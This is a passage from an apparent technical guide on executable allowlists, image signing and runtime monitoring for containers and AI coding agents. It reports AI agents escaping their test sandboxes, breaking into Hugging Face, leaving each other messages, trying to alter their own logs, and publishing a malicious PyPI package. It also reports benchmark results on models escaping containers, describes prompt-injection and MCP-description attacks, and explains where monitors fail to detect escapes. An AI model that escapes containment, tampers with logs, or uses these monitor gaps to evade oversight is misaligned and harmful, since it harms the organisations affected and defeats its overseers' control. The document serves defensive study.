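For an allowlist, this creates a poisoned baseline, a list of approved files that includes the attacker's. Suppose an organisation's system pulls the "latest" image every night, derives a file manifest, signs it and starts new containers. If it had pulled 0.69.6, each of these steps would have worked correctly and the malicious scanner would have been on the approved list by morning. The result would have been different with other ways of obtaining Trivy:

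| How the organisation gets Trivy | Layer-origin test | Hash test |
|---|---|---|
| Image fixed by the digest of an earlier, clean release | The malicious program never arrives | The malicious program never arrives |
| Newest image, with an automatic manifest | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Program downloaded for each job, with hashes from a reviewed release | Reports it | Reports it |
| Program downloaded for each job, with hashes taken automatically from the newest release | Reports it | Accepts it |

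The layer-origin test's reports in the last two rows are less useful than they look. The test would report every downloaded copy of Trivy, clean or malicious, so the operator would probably have exempted the scanner long before March. The hash test gives a useful warning only if somebody reviews a new release before adding its hash to the list.

Comparing the new manifest with the previous one before signing it can help the reviewer spot unexpected programs. If a build had left Bun and a GitHub runner in a web application's image, they would appear as new entries that nobody had asked for. With Trivy, the reviewer would see a new version number and a changed hash for the main program, as in any normal update. The same is true of the XZ library. Finding those two attacks would require examining the files or how they were built.

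Pinning an image by digest avoids unplanned changes, but it delays security patches until somebody updates the digest. An organisation that pins images therefore needs a regular process for testing and approving new releases.

### Signatures, provenance and transparency logs

Other controls work before deployment, when an organisation decides whether to accept an image. A signature shows who approved it. A provenance record states which source code and build system produced it. A transparency log is a public record of signing events whose operator can't alter or delete an entry without leaving evidence. Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, combine these in one design:

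1. After building an image, the build system contacts a central signing service, using a token that belongs to a particular user, and sends the image's digest.
2. The service creates a key pair for this signature alone, along with a short-lived certificate that names the user.
3. The service signs the digest, deletes the private key and submits the signature and certificate to a transparency log.
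4. The log returns a proof of inclusion, which uses a hash tree to show that the log contains the entry. The service stores the proof with the image.
5. Before a container starts, the cluster that will run it checks all this evidence.

The cluster accepts the image only if four conditions hold. The signature must match the digest of the image that the cluster has fetched. The certificate must come from a trusted authority and name an authorised user. The proof of inclusion must be valid, and the log must have recorded the event while the certificate was valid:

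t_start ≤ t_log ≤ t_end

In Fotiou and colleagues' design, the build system never holds a signing key, so an intruder there can't steal one and use it elsewhere for months. With Cosign, a widely used signing tool, the build system creates the temporary keys. Fotiou and colleagues argue that a separate service is easier to protect, although it also becomes a central target. Their prototype works with GitHub and GitLab and uses an existing public log, where entries usually appear about 12 minutes after submission. They call the overhead negligible but give no measurements, and they evaluate security by reasoning through three attacks rather than by experiment.

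The design rejects an image changed in transit, because its digest no longer matches the signature. It also rejects an unsigned image that an intruder has uploaded to the registry. The malicious Trivy images of 22 March had no matching release on GitHub, according to Robert, so a cluster that required a signature from Trivy's normal release process might have refused them, unless the attacker could also use the signing service.

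An intruder who has stolen an authorised user's identity can satisfy all four conditions. The log then contains a public record of the malicious signature, but somebody has to notice it. If the organisation checks the log at intervals of T_mon, the delay before detection, D, is

0 ≤ D ≤ T_mon

This assumes that the check flags the event as unauthorised. The entry has a real user's name and a valid signature, so the organisation has to compare the entry with its own record of planned releases.

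Provenance answers a different question from a signature, and would have helped unevenly in these incidents:

| Incident | What a provenance record could have shown |
|---|---|
| XZ Utils | That the release archive differed from the public repository, if the record required them to match |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | That the official build system had made it, which was true, but from commits outside the project's normal review |
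| LiteLLM | That no record from the project's own build pipeline existed for the malicious versions |
| Second Shai-Hulud campaign | That a new version had not come from the package's usual pipeline, if it had one |

The LiteLLM row relies on findings by the security companies Endor Labs and JFrog, as reported in VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* (2026). They found that the attackers had added the malicious code to the published packages, not to LiteLLM's source repository. A policy that accepted only packages with provenance from the project's pipeline would probably have stopped the attack. Microsoft recommends a related measure to npm maintainers, trusted publishing, which lets a known build pipeline publish a package without a long-lived token that somebody could steal. For Trivy, the provenance record would have helped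 only if the policy also checked the commits, because the build system was genuine.

Like an image digest, all this evidence covers only the image the cluster fetched, so it stays valid even if a process in the container later downloads and runs TruffleHog. The layer-origin and hash tests can report that program, but they can't show who built the image or from what source. To cover both Trivy-style and Shai-Hulud-style attacks, an organisation therefore needs controls before deployment and at run time.

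Waiting before deployment is a simpler defence that would have worked against several of these attacks. Fotiou and colleagues suggest accepting an image only after its entry has been in the log for a set time. If an organisation checks the log every hour and needs 30 minutes to investigate and block an image, a 90-minute wait gives it enough time to block a malicious image that the check detects. Elastic gives similar advice for packages, because waiting gives other people time to find problems.

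Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided Trivy 0.69.4, which was available for just under three hours, and both malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting works partly because other organisations install releases sooner and find the malware. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware because it had installed the new version within an hour. A day would have been far too short for XZ Utils, because the affected Debian images have tags dated 11 March 2024, 18 days before Freund's disclosure. An organisation that always waited that long would also run software with known flaws for 18 days after each fix.

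## Can the check reveal a container escape?

Malicious code that gets past approval or arrives later runs only inside its container at first. In a container escape, it gains access the operator never granted, either to the host machine or to other containers. The layer-origin and hash tests can report a program that an intruder brings in to prepare the escape, and a separate check on the host can report a program that the intruder adds there afterwards. Often, the escape itself happens without the start of any program that either check would report.

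An intruder may not need to start a program on the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models can escape containers, and counted an attempt as successful if the model read one particular file on the host.

### Before, during and after the crossing

Linux separates a container from its host mainly in two ways. Namespaces give a group of processes their own view of files, processes and the network. The container software also withholds most capabilities, the separate powers that together make up the root user's authority. An intruder can escape the container if the operator has set up too little separation, or if the container software or the kernel has a flaw.

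Suppose an intruder exploits the web server in the earlier example, whose image also contains a shell and Python. The escape has three stages: preparing inside the container, crossing to the host, and acting there.

| Stage | What the intruder does | Check on the container | Check on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Explores with the image's shell | Accepts it | Does not apply |
| Preparation | Downloads a compiled tool and starts it | Reports it | Does not apply |
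| Crossing | Uses an approved program to exploit a misconfiguration or a kernel flaw | Nothing to report | Nothing to report |
| Activity on the host | Reads files with the host's own shell | Does not apply | Accepts it |
| Activity on the host | Adds a new program and starts it | Does not apply | Reports it |

An escape is hard for the check to detect because the step that crosses from the container to the host is usually not a program start. If the operator has mounted a sensitive host directory in the container, the image's own shell may be able to read and change files there. A privileged container, which keeps nearly all of root's powers over the host, gives its approved programs even more access. A process can also exploit a kernel flaw through system calls, which Python can make as well as any compiled tool, and may gain new powers without starting another program.

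An executable alert is therefore usually evidence that somebody brought a tool into the container before trying to escape. The alert can come early enough to prevent the escape, but it doesn't show whether the tool worked. The lack of an alert is only weak evidence that nobody escaped, because an intruder may not have needed a new program.

Marchand and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model. During a security evaluation, the model found a misconfigured interface to Docker, a widely used container system, on the machine running the evaluation, and used it to start containers and read protected files. If such containers come from an ordinary image and run only its programs, everything in them passes both tests.

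### CVE-2019-5736: a container that could overwrite runc

Red Hat's *CVE-2019-5736* describes a flaw in how runc, the host program that starts containers, handled references to open files. A malicious container could overwrite runc and then run commands on the host. Oracle's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) lists runc up to version 1.0-rc6 and Docker before 18.09.2 as affected. The attacker had to be able to run a command as root in either a new container made from an image the attacker controlled or an existing container the attacker already had write access to.

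A check on the container would have given different results in these two cases. Both tests accept any program in an approved image, even an attacker's, but report any compiled program that the attacker adds to an existing container and starts. In either case, the attacker escapes the container by writing to a file on the host, and neither test examines that write.

The next time the host starts a container, it runs the altered runc. The name and path are still correct, but a hash test on the host detects the changed content unless the attacker's write can also update the reference hash. With its default settings, fapolicyd would accept the altered file because it checks only the path. IMA appraisal with plain hashes might give the altered file a valid new hash. IMA appraisal with signatures would refuse the file, but the host might then be unable to start any containers until somebody repaired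 runc.

Installing the patched runc changed its hash, so anyone with a list of approved hashes had to update the list at the same time.

Preventing the write was simpler than detecting its result. According to Red Hat, the flaw did not affect its Atomic Host 7 system, because runc was on a read-only file system there. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, SELinux mitigated the flaw if it was in enforcing mode. SELinux is a kernel feature that restricts which files each process can use. Red Hat rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 8.6. They disagree only about how difficult the attack is.

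### CVE-2025-23266: a host process that loaded a library from the image

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets programs in containers use NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), which many AI applications need. It relies partly on hooks, programs that run on the host while the container software sets up a container. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), a vulnerability record that NVIDIA wrote, describes a flaw in some of these hooks that let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on the settings a hook process received, and confirms that the attacker's code could run on the host. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that an attacker could gain root access to the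 host with a malicious library in a container image.

In this attack, the attacker puts a library in a read-only layer when building the image, so a file manifest made from the image would list it with a correct hash. The escape happens during container setup, when NVIDIA's own hook loads the library. A check on program starts in the container detects nothing unusual, and a similar check on the host accepts the hook because its file is unchanged.

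A host check that also covers shared libraries, as IMA and IPE can, might report the malicious library because it isn't on the host's list. But the check would have to apply that list to everything the hook loads, including files that belong to a container. If it accepted any library from an approved image, it would accept the malicious one too.

The risk is greatest for providers of shared GPU services, whose customers bring their own images. Providers can't infer from a customer's approval of an image that it is safe for the host. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. It affected the toolkit up to version 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator, which manages GPU software on Kubernetes, up to version 25.3.0. NVIDIA has released an update. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 18 July 2025, the day after the vulnerability record was published.

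### Why the host needs its own list

An organisation with drift detection may have no executable check on the host. Sysdig's policy applies only to containers, and Falco's rule for new programs also requires the process to be in a container.

Applying the layer-origin test to the host is not straightforward. An ordinary server has no image layers beneath a writable one, so its installed programs and an intruder's tool may be on the same writable file system. The operator therefore needs another record of what belongs there, such as the package database that fapolicyd uses, signatures on individual files, or a disk that dm-verity protects. A dm-verity disk is the closest equivalent to an image, and IPE can refuse to run programs from anywhere else.

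The host's list should also be separate from the containers' lists, because a combined list would allow every listed program in both places. The host needs runc, for example, but the web server's container does not, so runc should count as unexpected there. A diagnostic tool in one container's image may also have no legitimate use on the host.

Even a good allowlist for the host has the same gaps as a container's allowlist. A host may also have more approved programs for an intruder to misuse than a small image does, including a package manager and tools for controlling every container on the machine.

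### If the intruder takes over the sensor

An intruder who escapes the container and gains full control of the host may also be able to stop the sensor, falsify its reports, change its rules or delete alerts stored on the machine.

The sensor should therefore send each event to another machine immediately. Suppose a new tool starts in a container at 14:02:12, and the intruder gains root access to the host at 14:02:20 and stops the sensor at 14:02:25. A sensor that sends events within a second will have sent the alert about the tool before the intruder gains root access, but if it sends them in a batch once a minute, the alert may never leave the machine.

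A person who receives such an alert should not wait for a second one. Sysdig generally limits event notifications to one every five minutes, so an attack this fast might produce only one. The receiving system can also raise an alarm when a sensor stops sending its regular signals. This helps against an intruder who stops the sensor, but one who controls the kernel might keep the signals going and suppress the real events.

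IMA's measurement log can preserve some evidence from before the takeover, because a remote verifier can detect deleted entries. However, the TPM register resets when the machine restarts, and an intruder who controls the kernel can stop IMA from recording programs that run later.

Running the containers in a virtual machine adds another boundary and allows monitoring from outside. Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends hypervisor isolation as a bare minimum, with further restrictions on the container inside. But hypervisors have flaws too. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026) cites an automated testing tool that found 35 previously unknown vulnerabilities in QEMU and VirtualBox, two programs for running virtual machines.

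### Signals closer to the crossing

Falco also has rules for operations that are more specific to escapes than starting a new program is. The table lists rules at three maturity levels, and only the stable ones load by default.

| Event | Maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| A new program starts from a container's writable layer | Stable | Critical |
| A container writes to a kernel control file that known escapes have used | Stable | Critical |
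| A container loads a kernel module | Stable | Warning |
| An unexpected program changes its namespace | Incubating | Notice |
| The mount program starts in a privileged container | Incubating | Warning |
| A privileged container starts | Incubating | Info |
| A container opens a raw disk device | Sandbox | Critical |
| A container opens files under a path commonly used for host mounts | Sandbox | Warning |
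| A container attempts a write associated with CVE-2019-5736 | Sandbox | Warning |

The escape rules are useful mainly because they can detect what an approved program does. If the image's shell reads a host file through a mounted directory, the shell passes the layer-origin and hash tests, but the rule for host paths can report the access. The rule for CVE-2019-5736 likewise detects the write rather than the altered runc that starts later. Falco keeps that rule disabled even if an operator loads the sandbox set.

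These rules also raise false alarms. Container software changes namespaces in normal operation, such as when it creates a container. The namespace rule therefore has a long list of exceptions, and the maintainers recommend adjusting it further for each environment. Backup and monitoring containers often read the host's files legitimately. Some rules are also narrow. The host-path rule covers only a few conventional directory names, and the mount rule checks for a single program.

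Kernel flaws are a larger problem, because a process may exploit one through system calls that ordinary software also makes. A rule can match the distinctive behaviour of a known exploit but may miss a new one. Prompt patching helps against known flaws, and running the container in a virtual machine with its own kernel can limit the damage from unknown ones.

The rule for privileged containers identifies containers from which an intruder could easily reach the host. Starting one is not an attack, but the maintainers suggest treating any other alert from these containers as more suspicious. An unexpected executable in a privileged container therefore deserves a faster response than the same program in an ordinary one. If the new program changes its namespace a few seconds after starting, the two alerts together are much stronger evidence of an attempted escape than either alone.

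### SandboxEscapeBench: can AI models escape?

AI agents often run their commands in containers. Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench to test whether a model can escape from one. It has 18 scenarios at three layers: four in orchestration, eight in the software that runs containers and six in the kernel. The researchers deliberately added a known type of weakness to each scenario. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still isolated from the real host.

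The model gets a set of standard command-line tools and a shell in the container, usually with root access. It is told to escape but not which weakness is present. To succeed, it must return secret text from a file outside the container.

For the first results, in March 2026, each model had five attempts at each scenario, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. The researchers rated the scenarios' difficulty from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did well at levels 1 and 2, which a security professional should be able to solve in under 30 minutes. Each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 (95% confidence interval 26% to 56%) and in none at levels 4 and 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, all the successful escapes used known misconfigurations or published vulnerabilities.

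These results were out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier budget. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. The larger budget may explain some of the improvement, since success rates in the first tests also rose with the number of tokens.

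Many of the remaining failures occurred because the model crashed the container or the virtual machine while trying to escape:

| Model | Failed attempts | Failed attempts with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

If each model made all 90 planned attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 (84%). The median crash came 11% of the way through the attempt. An operator who investigates unexplained crashes could therefore discover an attempted escape that raised no executable alert.

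The benchmark had no monitoring and gave the models no incentive to avoid detection, so the results don't show how many escapes an executable check would have reported. In some attempts, models logged in to the virtual machine with default credentials instead of exploiting the intended weakness. An approved login program used with valid credentials passes both tests. An attacker can also exploit many misconfigurations using only the tools in the image.

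In harder scenarios, smaller models fell behind on tasks that required them to adapt and compile an exploit, among other skills. Both tests would report a newly compiled program when it started, so the check would probably reveal more of the difficult escapes than the easy ones. The alert would be much less useful in a container where an agent routinely compiles and runs new programs.

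## What does the check show about an AI agent that installs and writes code?

A new program in a web server's container is suspicious because the server has no ordinary reason to run one, but users expect a coding agent to install packages, compile code and test the compiled programs. The agent consists of a language model and a controlling program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that such tools run arbitrary code by design, since an agent has to run its code to see whether it works.

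A report of an unexpected executable is evidence of an attack only to the extent that attacked containers produce such reports more often than healthy ones:

strength of evidence = P(report | attack) / P(report | no attack)

Suppose that half of all attacks on a web server involve a new program, and that a healthy server produces a report on one day in 1,000. A report is then 0.5 / 0.001 = 500 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one, so it deserves immediate attention. If an agent compiles code in a container every day, there will be a report every day with or without an attack. The ratio is then about 1, and a report is almost no evidence either way.

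### Two coding sessions

Suppose an organisation gives its agents an image with a shell, Python and the Go compiler. In one session, an agent fixes a bug in a Go program and edits the code 20 times. After each edit, it runs the tests for the three packages that the edit affects. Go compiles each package's tests into a temporary program and starts it, so the session produces 20 × 3 = 60 unexpected executables.

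While analysing a sales spreadsheet in another session, the agent writes and runs 20 Python scripts. It also reads a web page with hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. One of the scripts carries out those instructions by reading a cloud password and sending it to a stranger's server.

| | Go session | Python session |
|---|---|---|
| New code that runs | 60 compiled test programs | 20 scripts |
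| Harm | None | A stolen password |
| Reports from either test | 60 | 0 |

The image's own Python runs all 20 scripts, so the check misses the theft because of the interpreter gap described earlier. The number of reports depends on the programming language, so the operator can't use it to judge the danger.

The number of reports also varies with the language and tools, for equally harmless reasons. Many Rust packages include a build script, which Rust's build tool compiles and starts before the project's own code runs, so even a build that runs no tests can produce several reports. A Python project usually gets its own virtual environment, a directory that holds its packages and a link to an existing Python. If the link leads to the image's Python, both tests accept it. But some installation tools download a separate copy of Python, and every script then starts an unexpected executable.

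Each edit to the Go program produces a new test program whose hash can't be listed in advance, so the operator has to decide which kinds of new program to expect.

### Four ways to define what belongs

The strictest arrangement puts every tool in the image and blocks everything else. The agent can still write Python scripts and use the image's compilers, but it can't run what it compiles. That may suit an agent that analyses data. A Go developer would have to send code to a separate build service for testing, and somebody would have to rebuild the image whenever a project needed another compiled tool. An image built to serve every project also contains many programs that an intruder could misuse.

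*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes something close to this for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. Its example sandbox for agent-generated code has an image pinned by digest, a read-only root file system and a writable workspace of up to 512 MiB. However, the example doesn't prohibit the agent from running programs in the workspace. The workspace is a mounted volume and the sandbox uses gVisor, two of the blind spots described earlier. An operator who copied this design and added an ordinary drift detector might therefore get no alerts, whatever the agent compiled.

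Another arrangement has a set-up phase in which a script installs the project's dependencies. The platform then hashes every executable in the container and records the hashes as the new baseline. After that, the sensor accepts executables that came from the image or were added by the script, and reports any others. For a layer-origin test, the platform must save the container as a new image after set-up, so that the added files are in a read-only layer.

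The drawback is that probably nobody has reviewed S. If one of the dependencies had carried the Shai-Hulud code, the baseline could have included Bun and TruffleHog. An organisation can limit the damage by withholding passwords until set-up is complete and by comparing S with the previous session's list for the same project. It must also prevent the agent from starting a new set-up phase, which would let the agent approve its own programs.

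A baseline of executables also misses changes to the text that describes an agent's tools, because the kernel treats that text as data. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the model reads a description supplied by each service to decide how to use it. A malicious service can change its description after approval and add hidden instructions. Podala Narasimha proposes applying the hash test to these descriptions. A gateway between the agent and its tools would record a hash of each description at approval and quarantine any service whose description later changes.

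A third possibility is to keep a strict list for the controlling program and a loose one for the workspace. The controlling program is ordinary software with a fixed set of files, so an unexpected executable in its container is as suspicious as one in a web server's container. In the workspace, the sensor only records what runs. The controlling program and the workspace need separate containers or user accounts because all workspace programs descend from the controlling program, so the sensor can't distinguish them by ancestry alone.

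Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, develop this separation furthest. They assume that an agent will sooner or later become malicious, because it reads so much unchecked material. Their design has three scopes: a monitor, the agent, and a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads or writes. For any file or other object e, a less trusted scope may never have more permissions than a more trusted one:

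P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

Execution has to work in the opposite direction, because running a file hands control to whoever wrote it. Lu and colleagues therefore define a permission called NoExecute, which the trusted scopes hold and the sandbox may lack. The agent can't run an outside script itself, but it can have the script run in the sandbox, where the script has access to less. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, tests each policy for violations of these rules before use. A user-space kernel then applies the policy to every system call. The rules can also depend on earlier events, so an agent that has read a sensitive file can lose the right to send data over the network.

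Lu and colleagues report no measurements, so the overhead of the second sandbox is unknown. They also assume that the user-space kernel has no flaws, though they concede that no software is flawless.

Finally, the operator can accept any file that came from an approved package source, much as fapolicyd accepts what the DNF package manager installs. The check would still report a tool that the agent downloads from an unknown website, but not a malicious package from the approved source. The Go test programs don't come from any package source, so the operator needs another rule for them, such as accepting whatever the image's compiler produces. That rule would also accept programs compiled from an attacker's source code.

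| Arrangement | Test program the agent compiles | Compiled tool from the approved source | Compiled tool from an unknown site | Malicious Python script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools in the image | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Accepted |
| Baseline recorded after set-up | Reported | Accepted if installed during set-up | Reported if installed later | Accepted |
| Strict list for the controlling program, loose list for the workspace | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Accepted |
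| Approved package source | Reported without a rule for compilers | Accepted | Reported | Accepted |

The last column is the same for every arrangement. For projects in compiled languages, the most workable combination is probably a strict list for the controlling program, a recorded baseline for installed tools, and a plain record of what the agent builds in its workspace. This still reports a new tool outside the workspace without producing 60 alerts for one bug fix.

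### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and went looking for the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. The agents' sandboxes typically offered a shell, Python, a browser and the ability to install packages from an internal copy of a service called Artifactory.

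The agents left their sandboxes by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service and using it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and gained administrator-level access to one of its Kubernetes clusters.

OpenAI's narrative of these events doesn't mention an alert about a new executable. The alerts it describes were for a network port scan on 27 June, an outage of the package service on 5 July and unusual identity-related requests on 19 July. Most of the code in the narrative could have run without an unexpected executable. The table shows what the layer-origin and hash tests would probably have done if they had been active on each system, as inferred from the descriptions.

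| What the agents did | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Left messages for one another in the package service | Nothing to report |
| Ran commands through plugin scripts in the package service | Both accept the service and any installed tools it starts |
| Ran a Python control script on Hugging Face's workers | Both accept it if Python came with the image |
| Used stolen passwords and access tokens | Nothing to report |
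| Adapted a published exploit for a kernel flaw on 19 July | Both report it if it was a newly compiled program in a container, which OpenAI doesn't specify |

Reports from the agents' own sandboxes would have been of little use. Agents being tested on writing exploits have good reason to compile new programs, and there were about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation. The check would have been much more useful on the package service, which had a fixed job and no obvious need to run newly compiled tools, so even one report there would have been alarming. A rule that flags services when they unexpectedly start a shell might also have detected the plugin commands, if those commands used a shell.

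The incident also shows a weakness of trusting an approved source. From 9 July, one agent tried to make the package service deliver an image the agent had chosen under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in the service's cache worked but found no evidence that any system fetched the image. If a system had fetched it, both tests could have accepted the programs inside, as with the malicious Trivy images, unless the operator had pinned the trusted image by digest.

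*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to understand the models' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the analysis and set the period it covered. That period ended on 13 July, six days before the agents used the kernel exploit, the step most likely to have involved a new executable.

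### Anthropic's PyPI package

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had also broken into real organisations during tests. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured, and a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI ran on 15 systems.

Whether the check would have revealed the package on those systems depends on its contents:

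| Contents of the package | Result on a system that installed it in a running container |
|---|---|
| Python source code only | Both tests accept it, as with LiteLLM |
| A compiled library that Python loads | Only a check that covers libraries reports it |
| A separate compiled program | Both tests report it when it starts |

If the package was already in the approved image, both tests would have accepted all three.

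An agent can write a Python package and upload it using only Python, so the check might not have produced a report in the agent's own container either. Limiting where the agent could send data would have been more useful, because a test that needs packages from PyPI rarely needs permission to publish there. Receiving systems that accepted everything from PyPI as approved would have let the package through, but a waiting period for new releases might have kept it out.

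### Linking program starts to the agent's actions

An agent's own log is an incomplete record of what it ran. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* cites Sysdig, which sells these guardrails, as finding about seven processes at the kernel level for each action that an agent logs. Sysdig calls this an early insight and gives no method, so the ratio may differ a lot between agents. The figure is plausible because a single entry such as "run the tests" can involve a shell, a build tool, a compiler, a linker and several test programs.

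The log may also be wrong. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors used. A kernel record is harder for an agent to alter, but it doesn't show why a program ran. Several research systems are designed to connect kernel records with agents' logs.

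Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, record the agent's conversation with its model along with its activity in the kernel. Agents usually encrypt their messages to the model, so AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the encryption library and reads the text before encryption and after decryption. Other probes record program starts, opened files and network connections. AgentSight then connects a model's reply to later events by three kinds of evidence:

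- The new process descends from the agent.
- The event follows the reply closely, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- The event contains a filename, web address or command from the reply.

Suppose the model replies with a command to run the Go tests, and a shell starts with exactly that command 200 milliseconds later. All three kinds of evidence connect the reply to the shell. The compiled test program may start half a minute later under a name the model never wrote, so only its descent from the shell connects it to the request. An operator could use these connections to group the session's 60 reports under the 20 commands that caused them, and look first at any program without a matching command.

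A second language model then examines the combined record for actions that don't fit the task. In one trial, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a C project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read a system file that lists user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's goal. An executable check might have reported programs from the build, but it would not have singled out the theft.

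The trial shows that the method can work, but it tested only one attack, which is too few to estimate a detection rate, and Zheng and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. The second model's analysis runs separately from the agent's work, so its verdict may come after the data has left. The model also reads the attacker's text, which might mislead it as it misled the agent. Over three runs of each task, recording added an average of 2.9% to the running time: 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a repository.

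Descent from the agent is no help when the agent leaves a file that an unrelated process uses later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, handle this by marking files as well as processes. The agent starts with a mark, and events pass it on:

| Event | Direction in which the mark passes |
|---|---|
| A process creates another | From parent to child |
| A process writes to a file | From process to file |
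| A process reads a file | From file to process |
| A process ends | From child to parent |

If m is 1 for a marked process or file and 0 otherwise, each event from x to y updates y as follows:

m_y ← m_y OR m_x

A file keeps its mark when a process renames it. In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate script on the host read the file tens of seconds after the agent had finished its main work, and Agent-Warden connected that read to the agent. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs on each of two computers, 120 runs in total. Cui and colleagues had prepared the actions in advance, so the runs show that the tracking is repeatable but don't test it against an agent trying to avoid it. The monitor added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of a demanding synthetic workload.

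Agent-Warden could help with an unexpected executable that a scheduled job starts overnight, because its mark on the file might show that an agent wrote it. Under the published rules, a process becomes marked when it reads a marked file, but the rules don't mention passing the mark from a program file to the process that runs it. A Python script would therefore mark the interpreter that reads it, while a compiled program might start unmarked, so an operator would need a rule for that case. The marks can also spread too far, because reading a marked file marks a process even if it doesn't use the contents, and they are lost after a restart.

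OpenAI relies more on monitoring the models' written reasoning. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement itself, after the event, and the report doesn't include how many false alarms the system raises in ordinary work.

### Does the program fit the user's request?

Suppose one user asks an agent to measure how many requests a website can handle. The agent writes, compiles and starts a program that sends thousands of requests a second. Another user asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake on the same website, and that agent builds and starts the same program. The file, its hash and the kernel's record of the start can all be identical. The only difference is what the user asked for, which the kernel doesn't record.

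*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) builds this argument into a proposed specification for systems that approve or refuse an agent's actions. A kernel sensor can detect a call to execve or a network connection, but it can't access the user's request, the conversation or the agent's reasoning, so Errico rules that kernel monitoring alone can't conform to the specification. The table applies AARM's four categories of action to new programs.

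| Category | Example | Can a kernel sensor decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Always forbidden | A new program connects to a known malicious address | Yes |
| Normally allowed, but refused in context | A new program sends out data just after the agent has read customer records | Only with information from the application |
| Normally refused, but allowed in context | A new program deletes test records at the user's request | No |
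| Postponed for lack of information | A new program changes passwords outside planned maintenance | It can flag the action but not settle the question |

Errico still recommends a kernel sensor as a backstop because it is the hardest of the options for an agent to bypass. A check inside the agent's own software has access to the user's request and the full conversation, but other code may start a program without going through it. An intermediary between the agent and its tools is harder to avoid, but it doesn't cover shell commands. Errico suggests layering the options because each covers a gap in another.

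The argument about the kernel is sound, but knowing the request doesn't make the decision easy. Errico proposes measuring how far an action has moved from the request by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, and asking for approval when the distance passes a threshold. One example of undesirable drift is a bug fix that grows into updating dependencies, but sometimes the fix requires those updates. A threshold low enough to catch every diversion would probably interrupt much useful work, and the specification includes no experiment showing where to set it.

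### Controls where new code is expected

If an operator can't tell good new programs from bad ones, limiting what any program can access is more useful than identifying each one. NVIDIA considers three such limits mandatory for agents.

The first limit is on network connections. With it in place, the script in the Python session could still have read the password, but it couldn't have sent it to a server the operator hadn't approved. The limit also applies to compiled programs, so it doesn't matter which language the agent uses.

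NVIDIA would also block the agent from writing files outside its workspace. One file this would stop is a malicious copy of Python or Node.js in a directory where the shell looks for programs. In a container, both tests would report that copy when it started, but blocking the write keeps it from being created. The block also covers text files, such as shell settings that run automatically in each new session.

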